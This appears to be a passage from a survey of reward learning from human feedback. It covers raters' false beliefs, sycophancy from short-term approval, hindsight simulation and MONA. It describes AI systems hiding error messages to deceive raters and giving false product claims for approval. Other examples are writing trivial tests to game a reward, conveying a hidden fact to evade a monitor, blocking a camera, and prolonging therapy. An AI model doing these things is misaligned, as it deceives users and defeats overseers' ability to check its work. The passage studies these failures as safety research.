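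The main difficulty is the number of questions. Asking about a whole lifetime of earnings was impractical, so Dominitz and Manski asked only about ages 30 and 40. A robot's clips can end in thousands of states, and each may need its own forecast. To ask about only a few, the engineer needs some model of how a person's expectations in one state relate to those in another. Forecasts can also change with the situation, and Manski warns that little is known about how people form expectations outside simple experiments.

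## Estimating a person's beliefs separately

Asking a person for forecasts can take a separate question for every state that matters. But their expectations in different states usually come from the same beliefs about how the world works, so an engineer can try to estimate those beliefs instead. In the eight-cell corridor, a value function has a separate number for each cell, but they all follow from the goal and one belief about whether the corridor wraps around.

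Estimating the map could also help when people judge decisions using a false one, a case where every learner that Marklund and Van Roy compared failed. The hard part is finding out what the person believes. A learner that accounts for someone's belief in the wrap-around corridor doesn't have to infer a nonexistent prize at the left wall to explain why they approve of a bump.

### Reading beliefs from actions

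Much of the work on this problem uses people's actions instead of their comparisons. In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009), Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum looked for the goal that would make a person's actions sensible. Later models infer beliefs as well. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a general formula, which for a belief that never changes simplifies to

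$$P(\text{goal},\text{belief}\mid\text{actions}) \propto P(\text{goal})\,P(\text{belief})\prod_t P(a_t\mid s_t,\text{goal},\text{belief})$$

Each pair of a goal and a belief starts with a weight. After each observed action, that weight is multiplied by the probability that someone with this goal and belief would take the action.

Suppose a person steers the robot with two buttons and presses left in cell 1. They may want the treasure in cell 7 and think the corridor wraps around, or they may know about the walls and want the robot at the left end. If people press the button they think is best 90% of the time, this press is equally likely under both explanations. In cell 5, the first explanation predicts a press to the right and the second a press to the left, so seeing the person press right once multiplies the odds of the first explanation over the second by nine.

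A third explanation also fits every button press. The person may know about the walls but consider bumping into the left one as good as reaching the treasure. Such a person would favour the same button as the mistaken treasure-seeker in every cell, so the observer can reject this explanation only through P(goal), by assuming in advance that people rarely want robots to hit walls.

The formula also needs a model of human error. Treating errors as random noise fails when people repeat the same mistake, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) instead inferred preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning.

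### Learning the map from tasks with known goals

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, first observe people doing tasks with known goals. Because the goal is known, a strange action is evidence about the person's beliefs. The learner can then use its estimate of those beliefs to interpret behaviour in a task with an unknown goal.

For each training task i, the researchers know the reward function R_i and record which action the person takes in each state. They assume that the person favours actions that look good on their own map, T:

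$$\pi_i(a|s)=\frac{e^{Q_i(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q_i(s,a')}},\qquad Q_i(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T}\big[R_i(s,a,s')+\gamma V_i(s')\big]$$

Here V_i(s) is the logarithm of the sum in the first denominator, which acts as a softened maximum of the Q-values. The learner knows neither Q nor T, so it adjusts both to reduce

$$-\sum\log\pi_i(a|s)+\frac{\rho}{2}\sum\delta_i(s,a)^2$$

The first sum is large when the model gives low probability to what the person did. In the second sum, δ is the difference between the two sides of the equation for Q, so this sum is large when the Q-values don't follow from the map. The constant ρ balances the two sums. Each task has its own Q, but all tasks share one T.

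The sharing matters because too many maps can explain what a person does in a single task. If the treasure is always in cell 7, a person who presses left in cell 1 might think that left jumps straight to cell 7. The researchers can test this by moving the treasure to cell 0. If the person still presses left in cell 1, a belief in the jump poorly explains the press, because the jump would take the robot away from the treasure. Reddy and colleagues also try a second restriction, which allows only beliefs in which each button does what some button really does, as when a person has mixed up the controls.

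They tested the method on a seven-by-seven grid with simulated users who had mixed up the direction buttons. It estimated the users' beliefs about the buttons more accurately when it had more training tasks. A standard method for inferring rewards from actions failed when it assumed that these users knew the real controls, but recovered accurate rewards when it used the estimated beliefs. A method that learned the rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

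Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land between two flags. Each of the nine possible landing sites served as a task with a known goal. Players often crashed, and the learner inferred that their actions were better suited to a slower version of the game with weaker forces. For each button press, an assistant computed where the craft would have gone in the slower game and chose the real action that came closest. With this help, players landed significantly more often and crashed less. Their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

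The estimated physics was clearly useful, but this doesn't prove the players believed it. A player who understands the game but reacts too slowly might make similar mistakes, and Reddy and colleagues accept that people may know the real rules and still plan with simpler ones. The assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, which could make the game easier for anyone. The researchers recovered unknown rewards only from simulated users. With people, they tested only whether the estimated map could improve the controls.

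### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Reddy and colleagues found that learning the map was usually too difficult in practice when the rewards of the training tasks were unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann explain why such difficulties are fundamental. They divide a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy. Biases, slips and false beliefs are all part of the planner.

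Suppose the observer knows the environment and exactly what the person would do in every state. For any reward function at all, some planner still turns it into that behaviour. Here are four explanations of the person steering the robot in the corridor:

| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| The treasure is good and steps are costly | Plans well, but on the wrap-around map |
| 1 for pressing the button the person actually presses, 0 for the other | Takes the highest immediate reward |
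| 0 for everything | Presses the same buttons whatever the reward |
| The treasure is bad and steps are pleasant | Reverses the reward, then plans well on the wrap-around map |

All four predict the same button presses, and no further observation can distinguish them. A robot that accepted the last one would try to keep the person away from the treasure.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every explanation has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a program for the behaviour itself. The second and third rows add very little to such a program, so they are among the simplest explanations. The fourth row adds only two reversals to the first, so preferring simplicity barely helps to distinguish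 what the person wants from its exact opposite.

They also conjecture that a sensible explanation is much longer than the simplest ones. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account of the planner would have to include how large this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is qualitative, and even the proven part assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest.

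People do infer one another's preferences, often with similar results. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how they reason, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone. An engineer has to supply similar assumptions.

Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, reply that the impossibility result depends on leaving the planner unspecified. If the learner assumes that people plan well and is uncertain only about their map, it can reject the last three rows of the table. This is a substantial restriction, but it doesn't rule out the person who knows about the walls and likes hitting one, because that person also plans well. Gong and Zhang accept that some ambiguity remains.

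Another possibility is to learn the planner from data, as Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to do. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an early version of this work as promising. That version starts with a flexible planner that behaves almost rationally, then adapts it to fit systematically irrational behaviour. Starting from near-rational behaviour is itself an assumption about people, and so is training the planner on tasks with known rewards.

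Economists face the same problem when they study choices over time, such as whether to stay in education. Rust, and later Magnac and Thesmar, showed that such choices don't determine people's utilities without further assumptions. Economists usually fix the discount factor, the distribution of random influences on choice and the utility of one option. They also commonly assume that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, which rules out false beliefs.

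Marklund and Van Roy suggest that learning from comparisons between trajectories may require weaker assumptions than learning from actions, because a trajectory includes outcomes. Pressing left shows what a person is trying to do, but not whether they are pleased with the result. To distinguish the mistaken treasure-seeker from the person who likes the wall, an engineer could ask each to choose between two clips. In the first, the robot steps from cell 6 into the treasure, and in the second, it bumps into the left wall ten times. If people choose by bootstrapped return, the treasure-seeker scores the first clip at 9 and the second at −10 + 9 = −1, and almost always picks the first. The wall-lover scores both at 0 and picks at random. The engineer could therefore tell the two people apart by repeating this comparison a few times, even though they press the same buttons everywhere.

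This works only if people respond to what happened. If they judge decisions instead, the treasure-seeker thinks every bump was the right move and so also picks at random. Marklund and Van Roy make the suggestion in a closing remark and do not give a theorem comparing the two kinds of data.

### Ratings from people with the wrong map

Gong and Zhang study people who rate a robot's behaviour without knowing what the robot can do. In their example, a robot vacuum gets stuck on hardwood, so it sensibly avoids the living room. An owner who doesn't know this may give it a low rating, and a learner may conclude that the owner doesn't care about clean floors elsewhere.

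They assume that the person imagines how a good robot would act on their own map and rates each clip by how closely it matches:

$$\text{rating}=m\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\tilde\pi(a_i|s_i)\Big)^{1/n}$$

Here m is the highest possible rating, and π̃ is the policy the person imagines. Suppose m is 10 and the person who believes the corridor wraps around expects the best action with probability 0.9. Two steps left from cell 1 then earn a 9, although the second is a bump. Two steps right earn a 1, and a step left followed by a step right earns a 3. As with the regret model, the rating depends on the actions, not on where the robot ends up.

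The learner keeps one probability distribution over reward functions and another over the maps a person might have in mind. It draws samples from both, works out the policy a person with each sampled reward function and map would expect, and predicts the ratings. It then shifts the distributions towards the samples that best predicted the real ratings.

Gong and Zhang tested this on a grid with one good corner and one bad one, using simulated people who had confused the robot's controls. The table shows how far each learned reward function was from the true one, so lower is better:

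| Learner | Up and down swapped | All directions rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Gong and Zhang's method | 12.2 | 12.6 |
| Adapted earlier method that also learns a map | 16.4 | 17.6 |
| Gong and Zhang's method, assuming a correct map | 26.7 | 24.0 |
| Standard method, assuming a correct map | 23.3 | 28.0 |

When up and down were swapped, the two learners that assumed a correct map moved towards the opposite of the true rewards. The test favoured learning both unknowns, because the simulated people rated clips by the formula the learner assumed. Their rewards also had a simple form that depended on how close the robot was to the two corners. Gong and Zhang acknowledge that an unknown map worsens the usual ambiguity in reward learning, and they rely on assumptions about the shape of the distributions to limit it.

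In their study with people, a robot fetched coffee and could use an umbrella in the rain, at the risk of spilling the coffee. Some participants saw a humanoid and others a plainer mobile robot, with 12 valid responses for each. On a five-point scale, participants rated the humanoid as more likely to spill (3.58 against 2.92), although the researchers had made it less likely to spill. They also cared more about the humanoid getting wet (3.67 against 2.83). From ratings of seven demonstrations, the full method recovered both differences, while the version that assumed a correct map got the difference in preferences backwards.

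This is encouraging, but the robot's appearance changed what people wanted as well as what they believed. The check also covers only the direction of two differences between small groups, so it provides little evidence of whether the method can measure an individual's beliefs.

### Changing the map while keeping the goal

The delivery game left open whether a different map would change people's answers. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested this in a randomised trial with 211 people. Participants helped plan routes for an elf who wanted a cookie on the far side of a grid full of holes. Each was randomly assigned to read either that the ground was stable and the edges completely safe, or that it was slippery and the elf could slide into a hole. The goal was the same in both groups, and nobody saw the elf walk,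 so her movements could not change their beliefs.

Participants then rated how likely the elf was to slip on a path near the edge, and gave three kinds of feedback. They chose between two routes, corrected a route by dragging points on it, and placed obstacles that forced her to replan. The researchers measured whether each person's feedback was closer to the best routes for stable ground or for slippery ground.

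Reading that the ground was stable shifted people's feedback towards the direct routes by about one standard deviation. The change in perceived risk accounted for roughly 55% of this shift on maps drawn as grass and about a third on maps drawn as ice. Shaheen and colleagues found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback, so switching from comparisons to corrections may not avoid the problem.

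The researchers assigned the instructions at random, so the trial is good evidence that a description of the environment changes feedback even when the goal doesn't. The split between perceived risk and other influences is less certain, because the researchers did not assign perceived risk. Some people may also have taken a warning about edges as a request to avoid them. Each plan ran from start to goal, so the beliefs concerned what would happen along the route. The trial did not test whether people add a value for what follows the end of a short clip.

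### When raters see only part of what happened

A person can understand the environment perfectly and still be wrong about what the system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI assistant that installs software and can hide its error messages. If the log is empty, the user can't tell whether the assistant did nothing or hid a failed installation.

Lang and colleagues represent the rater's belief as a probability B(s|o) for each sequence of events s, given the observations o. If G(s) is the true return of those events, the rater scores what they see by the average

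$$\text{score}(o)=\sum_s B(s|o)\,G(s)$$

and chooses between two observed sequences by the logistic rule. Standard reward learning treats this score as the return itself, so it trains the system to produce events that look good to the rater.

Lang and colleagues prove that if this leads to a policy worse than the best one, the policy has at least one of two faults, provided that the same events always produce the same observations. The policy looks at least as good as the best one but is worse, so the average gap between how good it looks and how good it is must be larger. One fault, which they call deceptive inflation, is that the rater overestimates the policy more than it would the best one, for example because the policy hides errors. The other, overjustification, is that the policy sacrifices performance to stop the rater from underestimating it, for example by filling its output with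 unnecessary logs to look busy.

Knowing the rater's beliefs helps, but it may not be enough. Suppose the user thinks that 10% of empty logs hide a failure:

| What happened | What the user sees | True return | Another return that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation succeeded | Success message | 6 | 6 |
| Installation failed | Error message | −5 | −5 |
| Assistant did nothing | Empty log | 0 | −1 |
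| Installation failed and assistant hid it | Empty log | −5 | 4 |

An empty log scores 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5 with the true returns and 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 4 = −0.5 with the alternative. The user would therefore make the same choices in both cases, however many times the engineer asked. But an assistant trained on the alternative would gain 9 points by hiding a failure, and would prefer failing an installation and hiding it to leaving the computer alone.

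Lang and colleagues prove that this kind of ambiguity can be large, but that it disappears in some settings. Here we can remove it by assuming that the user cares only about the state of the computer, which makes a hidden failure exactly as bad as a visible one. The learner can then give both a value of −5 and calculate that doing nothing is worth 0. The assumption would be wrong for a user who also minds the concealment.

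The answer still depends on the 10% estimate being right. If the user actually suspects a hidden failure 30% of the time, an empty log scores −1.5, and a learner that assumes 10% puts the value of doing nothing at about −1.1. The assistant should leave the computer alone whenever an installation has more than a 55% chance of failing, but one using this estimate would go ahead until the chance reached 65%. This error is moderate and doesn't reward hiding failures. Lang and colleagues also prove a robustness result, and in small experiments they find that modelling what the rater can't see can improve performance. They stress that major conceptual difficulties remain.

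Marklund and Van Roy suggest combining this approach with the bootstrapped return, so that a learner would account for both what people think has happened and what they expect next. An engineer would then have to estimate both sets of beliefs, and the answers could be ambiguous in both ways.

The 10% in the example is partly a belief about the assistant's habits. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Lang and Forré, focuses on such beliefs as part of the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully check. Training can make these beliefs out of date. If the assistant learns to hide every failure, a larger share of empty logs will come from hidden failures, but the user will stop seeing error messages and may trust the assistant more.

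## Feedback on actions whose consequences come later

Someone who rates a chatbot's advice about a job offer right after reading it can only go by what they expect to happen. They are unsure about the future, whereas the user who wonders what is missing from an empty log is unsure about the past. When consequences come later, feedback also loses a protection that made some false beliefs harmless in earlier sections.

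### Where training stops

When people compare clips with a shared start, their expectations can enter the learned reward as a potential-based shaping term, which leaves the best policies unchanged. But this works only if the robot trains on complete runs. If a training run stops in state s_T, the learned rewards along it add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T) - V(s_0)$$

where V is the person's own value function. The last term is the same for every run from the same start. On a complete run V(s_T) is zero, because nothing follows the treasure. On a shorter run it is the person's forecast, and the robot collects it as if it had come true.

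The person who believes that the walled corridor wraps around gives cell 0 a value of 9 and cell 1 a value of 8. Suppose the robot starts in cell 1 and training runs last six steps. Walking right to the treasure totals −4, while going to the left wall and bumping into it totals −5, so the robot learns to fetch the treasure. If runs last only four steps, going to the wall totals −3 and walking right totals −4, so the robot learns to stand at the wall. The person's answers and the learned reward function are the same in both cases.

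When developers train a language model, each episode usually ends with the response being judged. The score then includes everything the rater expects to follow from the response, and later events don't correct it.

The robot can only move to cells that the person already overrates, but a chatbot can change the person's forecast by talking them into overrating a product. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call the person's forecast after a conversation the conversation's foresight value. They argue that training a system to raise this value rewards it for making people too optimistic, which leads them to make worse decisions.

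### One purchase, judged twice

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution. Such a set is worth $1,500 to them, and one without 8K is worth $300. The shop sells a $1,000 set that has 8K and a $700 set that doesn't, but the shopper can't see the specifications. One chatbot recommends the $1,000 set. Another claims that the $700 set has 8K. Counting each $100 as one point, the shopper would judge the two as follows:

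| Advice | Benefit expected after the conversation | Benefit after delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the $1,000 set | 5 | 5 |
| Buy the $700 set, which supposedly has 8K | 8 | −4 |

Right after the conversations, the false advice leads by 3 points, so under the logistic rule the shopper prefers it 95% of the time. After delivery it trails by 9 points, and the shopper prefers it about once in 8,100 comparisons, even though what the shopper wants has not changed.

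Learning goals and expectations separately doesn't solve this on its own. Neither conversation has any worth in itself, so a learner that fits r and V could correctly set r to 0 for both conversations and V to 5 and 8. If the engineer then discards V, as Marklund and Van Roy recommend, no reward is left to train on, because everything the shopper cares about happens later. To use r, the engineer would have to extend the training run to the delivery, in reality or in a simulation.

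### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In a short first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

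OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) later gave a longer account. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and neither account quantifies how much each change contributed.

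Like the new reward signal, the tests before release had a short horizon. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and went with the users' reactions. It later promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

The episode shows that approval in the moment can be a poor guide, but it is less clear that false forecasts were the cause. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to "your business plan is brilliant" may be acting on a mistaken belief that the plan will succeed. They may also simply enjoy the praise, in which case the rating accurately reports something they like, though they might not choose it on reflection. Asking them again after the business has opened would help to distinguish these explanations.

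Some harms take longer to appear than a bad purchase. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI use brought early productivity gains and a gradual loss of expertise. They argue that training on immediate preferences can make such harms worse. But their paper synthesises other research, and they don't claim that training is the only cause. *Position* (2026) adds a commercial explanation, arguing that retention goals and usage-based pricing favour smooth conversations, while companies rarely measure longer-term outcomes.

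### Asking again later

The direct remedy is to wait for the outcome. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces BITE, a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation twice. In the paper's example, a student asks for travel suggestions and rates the conversation for usefulness, clarity, harmlessness, relevance, accuracy and trustworthiness. When a booking confirmation later reaches her email, the extension asks whether she would rate the conversation differently.

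Eight people used BITE for two weeks and rated 71 of 182 conversations a second time. Ratings changed most for trust and relevance, and most changes in trust were decreases (p = 0.045). Participants attributed these changes to checking other sources or revisiting their options, not just to the passing of time. With so few people and six qualities to compare, this is only weak evidence of a general pattern. A booking email doesn't prove that the person followed the chatbot's advice.

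Gebreegziabher and colleagues don't treat either rating as the correct one, and they haven't used the ratings to train a model. Later ratings also have problems as a training signal, since people who judge by results may mark down good advice that turned out badly by chance. Waiting for later ratings also means letting people act on bad advice, and the consequences of choosing a career may take years to appear.

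### Simulating what happens next

Liang and colleagues use simulation to shorten the wait for consequences. After each conversation, a real or simulated customer acts on the advice. A language model then serves as a world model and generates the outcome, such as whether the television has 8K, before the rater compares the conversations. The developer can leave the conversation out of the world model's prompt so that the chatbot can't improve the simulated television by praising it. The chatbot can still influence which television the customer buys, which is a proper part of giving advice.

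The researchers tested this method on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each case had three options, each with a price and eight features. The customer had to ask the chatbot about the features. The chatbot could see the shop's information, which left some features unspecified. The language model Llama-3.1-70B played the customer and rater, and simulated the outcomes. For each task, the researchers collected 11,000 comparisons from Llama and used 10,000 to train smaller chatbots.

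The researchers had specified a feature each customer needed, so they could measure how well the advice worked. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the feature scored −1. Buying a product with the feature scored the lowest price among such products divided by the price paid, so the cheapest one scored 1. The results below are for shopping advice from Llama-2-7B, with customer ratings rescaled to between −1 and 1. DPO is direct preference optimisation, and PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a separate reward model.

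| Training method | When the rater judged | Average rating | True outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediately | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |

With PPO and immediate feedback, the ratings were nearly perfect, but the average outcome was −0.71, which means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something without the feature they needed. Buying nothing would have been better for them. Hindsight raised the average outcome to 0.18, which is still far below the outcome of the best purchase.

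Liang and colleagues then tested two Llama-3-8B chatbots with 200 people. Each person received a requirement, questioned one of the chatbots, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return their purchase.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
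|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True outcome | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings barely differed, so a developer who used only those ratings couldn't have told which chatbot gave better advice. This is strong evidence that feedback after an outcome can expose false claims about a product. But the researchers gave people their goals, and people learned the result within minutes. The experiment provides much less evidence about advice whose effects are slow or hard to measure.

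The main training data also contained no human feedback. To check their simulated rater, Liang and colleagues asked 30 people to judge each of ten pairs of conversations. The rater's choice of the better shop matched the majority's in all ten cases, which is reassuring, but ten pairs are only a tiny part of the data.

How much of the future a rater needs to see depends on how slowly the consequences arrive. Liang and colleagues prove that, if the rater sees N steps of consequences, the difference between two scores is off by at most

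$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

If γ is 0.9 and rewards lie between −1 and 1, the limit is about 6.3 points after ten steps, enough to reverse most choices, and about 0.09 after 50. The limit covers everything after the simulation ends, but not mistakes within it.

### When the simulator is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator's mistakes do less harm than a person's because the chatbot's words cannot influence the simulator's mistakes. The chatbot therefore has no incentive to create new mistakes, but it can still learn to exploit the ones the simulator already makes.

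Suppose the simulator gives the $700 television 8K in 60% of the simulated purchases, although the real one never has it. In those cases, the rater sees a benefit of 8 from the false advice and 5 from the honest advice. In the other 40%, the benefit from the false advice is −4 instead. Overall, the rater prefers the false advice 57% of the time, so training rewards the false advice.

This is the wrong lesson even by the simulator's own estimate, which gives the false advice an average benefit of 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 4 = 3.2, less than 5. The false advice still wins because a choice between two outcomes shows little about how much better one is, so frequent small gains outweigh less frequent large losses. A rater who could judge the average of many simulated purchases would prefer the false advice only if the set had 8K in more than 75% of them.

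Liang and colleagues tried a weaker simulator by having Llama-2-7B simulate the outcomes for its own training. With PPO, the average true outcome fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback. This suggests the method can work with a less accurate simulator, but it doesn't show what would happen if the simulator consistently favoured a certain kind of bad advice.

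A correct simulation can also reveal too little. In one case, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $770 and $950, but a chatbot trained with hindsight said that only the $950 one did. The customer bought it and would learn only that it had adjustable racks. Like the user looking at an empty log, a rater who sees only this can't tell that the chatbot was wrong about the cheaper model. Liang and colleagues also tested a version that reveals more about the options, and they expect complex, multi-stage decisions to need simulations that adapt to the situation.

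### From TAMER to MONA

A developer can also leave the trainer's forecast of consequences in the feedback and stop the agent from planning beyond it. TAMER, a framework that Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, trains an agent from a person's praise and criticism as it acts. The agent learns to predict the feedback for each action and takes the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't add up the feedback it might receive later, because the trainer is supposed to have considered the consequences already. This is close to acting greedily on a learned advantage.

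Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use a similar arrangement to prevent an agent from learning plans that people can't evaluate. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent chooses the action that maximises

$$r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[v(s')\big]$$

where v is the total reward it can expect to collect from the next state onwards. MONA replaces this with

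$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's approval, meaning an estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer must give this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

A forecast can be safer to use as reward when the agent plans less far ahead. In the three-state example, an agent that treats value as reward and maximises the long-run average of that reward never leaves the intermediate state. An agent that considers only its next step moves to the goal, because the goal's value of 19.81 is higher than the intermediate state's 18.63.

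Farquhar and colleagues use the term multi-step reward hacking for an undesired strategy that earns a high score only through a combination of steps. In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. The tests' score depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they were demanding.

Suppose easy and thorough tests both earn a reward of 0.9, and the model's code then passes all the easy tests but only 60% of the thorough ones. Ordinary training adds the two steps' rewards and favours the easy tests, by 1.9 to 1.5. MONA trains the test-writing step only on that step's reward of 0.9, so the model has no incentive to make the tests easier. It also has no incentive to make them thorough, unless the overseer's approval covers thoroughness.

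In the experiment, ordinary training taught the model to write tests that all had the same answer, which made them trivial to pass. The MONA model earned less measured reward, but its code did better on separate high-quality tests. The researchers had told the model to program badly at the start so that training would have something to improve.

In another experiment, a model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning a sensitive fact, then make its decision from the summary alone. With ordinary training, it learned to convey the fact through the summary's tone while avoiding a monitor's penalties, but with MONA it did not. These two experiments show that MONA can remove the incentive to prepare for a later reward, but both had only two steps and neither used human foresight. Language models scored the tests and monitored the summaries.

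### When the overseer's foresight is poor

The researchers tested longer plans on a small grid where an agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in. An agent that plans far enough ahead can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole, which earns 2 points before the step penalties. When approval was perfect, calculated from a policy that behaves as intended, a MONA agent pushed in one box and did not block the camera.

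Farquhar and colleagues then added random noise to the approval. The noisier it was, the further ahead the agent had to plan to complete the task, and planning further ahead made it more likely to block the camera. But even with a lot of noise, they could choose a planning horizon that gave good results without hacking. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the contrast between MONA and ordinary training, and began to test approval that a model learns.

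Random noise is easier to handle than a false belief. The overseer who thinks the corridor wraps around believes each step left is the best action and approves of it, so a MONA robot that follows this approval walks to the wall and stays there.

MONA also loses good plans that the overseer can't follow. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. It looked like a blunder to top players, who only later recognised it as brilliant. A MONA agent would have little chance of learning such a move from their approval. The researchers therefore advised against using MONA for the systems of 2025. They proposed it for more capable systems, whose bad plans people may be unable to detect.

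MONA doesn't solve the television problem either, because the false advice gets its high score in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA cannot fix this kind of sycophancy. Their analysis shows that the agent can still benefit from influencing the approval for its current action, but no longer from influencing later approvals.

Farquhar and colleagues disagree with Liang and colleagues about whether overseers should see outcomes. In one version of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the decision-making model completed each task, and the result determined the summary's approval. The agent again learned to convey the sensitive fact through the summary's tone, this time to influence the frozen model. Farquhar and colleagues therefore prefer to base approval on whether a plan looks good in advance, and would use other methods against flattery. Simulated customers could have a similar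 weakness, since a chatbot can steer them towards products that the simulator overrates.

Whether to use hindsight or an overseer's forecast depends on what the developer can check. A shop can look up whether a television has 8K resolution, so feedback in hindsight is a practical way to stop a shopping assistant from making false claims. An agent that can block the camera can fake the outcome, so it may be safer to rely on the overseer's forecast, even if this means losing some good plans.

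### Whole conversations and longer tasks

Collecting preferences over whole conversations lets people judge more of the consequences before training stops. However, Lambert (2025) notes in the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers normally collect a preference only for the response to the last prompt. *MUSIC* (2025) identifies this as a reason reward models struggle to evaluate entire conversations. Comparing two long conversations also takes people more time and effort than comparing two responses. In *InterMT* (2025), people can choose the better reply at a particular turn or compare complete conversations that began with the same question.

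Judging each reply separately can miss harm that builds up over a conversation. *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (2025) simulated five-turn conversations and used language models to rate both the individual replies and the whole conversation. Some replies that seemed acceptable on their own made the overall conversation worse.

Training over several turns is not enough if the scores are easy to exploit. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), researchers trained a model on conversations with simulated users and rewarded it with the average score of its replies. The model still exploited the reward model in some of the same ways as in single-turn training, such as asking several questions at once.

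A preference between whole conversations can still depend on a forecast. If the conversation about televisions ends when the shopper decides to buy, the shopper knows no more about the set's resolution than before. Training on ten replies instead of one doesn't help if the outcome comes after the tenth.

Some developers reward an observed event instead of relying on a rater's forecast. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) defines a problem in which the agent gets its reward only when a later message shows that it has succeeded, for example by resolving an issue or making a sale. The reward then doesn't depend on the rater's expectations, but the chosen event may not be what the customer wants. For instance, both television chatbots would earn the reward for a sale.

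*Prompt reinforcing for long-term planning of large language models* (2025) presents a way to partly separate immediate and future benefits. After each turn, a language model generates feedback that combines a short-term signal, such as the user's mood, with an estimate of long-term value. But that estimate is the model's prediction, not the user's. If a user is pleased because they believe a false promise, their mood already reflects their own forecast, and the developer would need to know about that belief to remove the forecast's effect from the short-term signal.

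Similar methods exist for agents that carry out tasks over several turns. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) describes a version of direct preference optimisation that covers the whole task. This works best if the task finishes before anyone judges it. A person can check whether an agent has booked the right flight, but someone comparing two newly written programs may still have to guess which will be easier to maintain in a year.

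### Therapy and shutdown

Marklund and colleagues give two hypothetical cases in which the choice of horizon could matter in practice. One is the AI therapist that could learn to value one-minute exercises for their own sake. Suppose the learned reward is 2 for a session with such an exercise and 5 for the session that completes the cure, after which treatment ends. Repeating the exercise for 20 sessions gives a total reward of 40, while curing the patient in the sixth session, after five sessions with the exercise, gives 15.

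A therapist that maximises total reward would therefore keep the patient in treatment. One trained with MONA would compare only the options for the current session and choose the cure as soon as it was possible, because 5 is more than 2. This approach depends on the overseer recognising when the patient is ready for something harder. If patients gave the ratings, they might prefer a comforting session to a difficult exercise that would help them more.

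Rewarding only recovery would remove the benefit of repeating easy exercises, but the developer would have to wait for patients to recover or simulate recovery accurately. Marklund and colleagues expect that a well-meaning company would notice and correct endless one-minute exercises. They worry that the system might then find another intermediate step to repeat, which the company would also have to correct.

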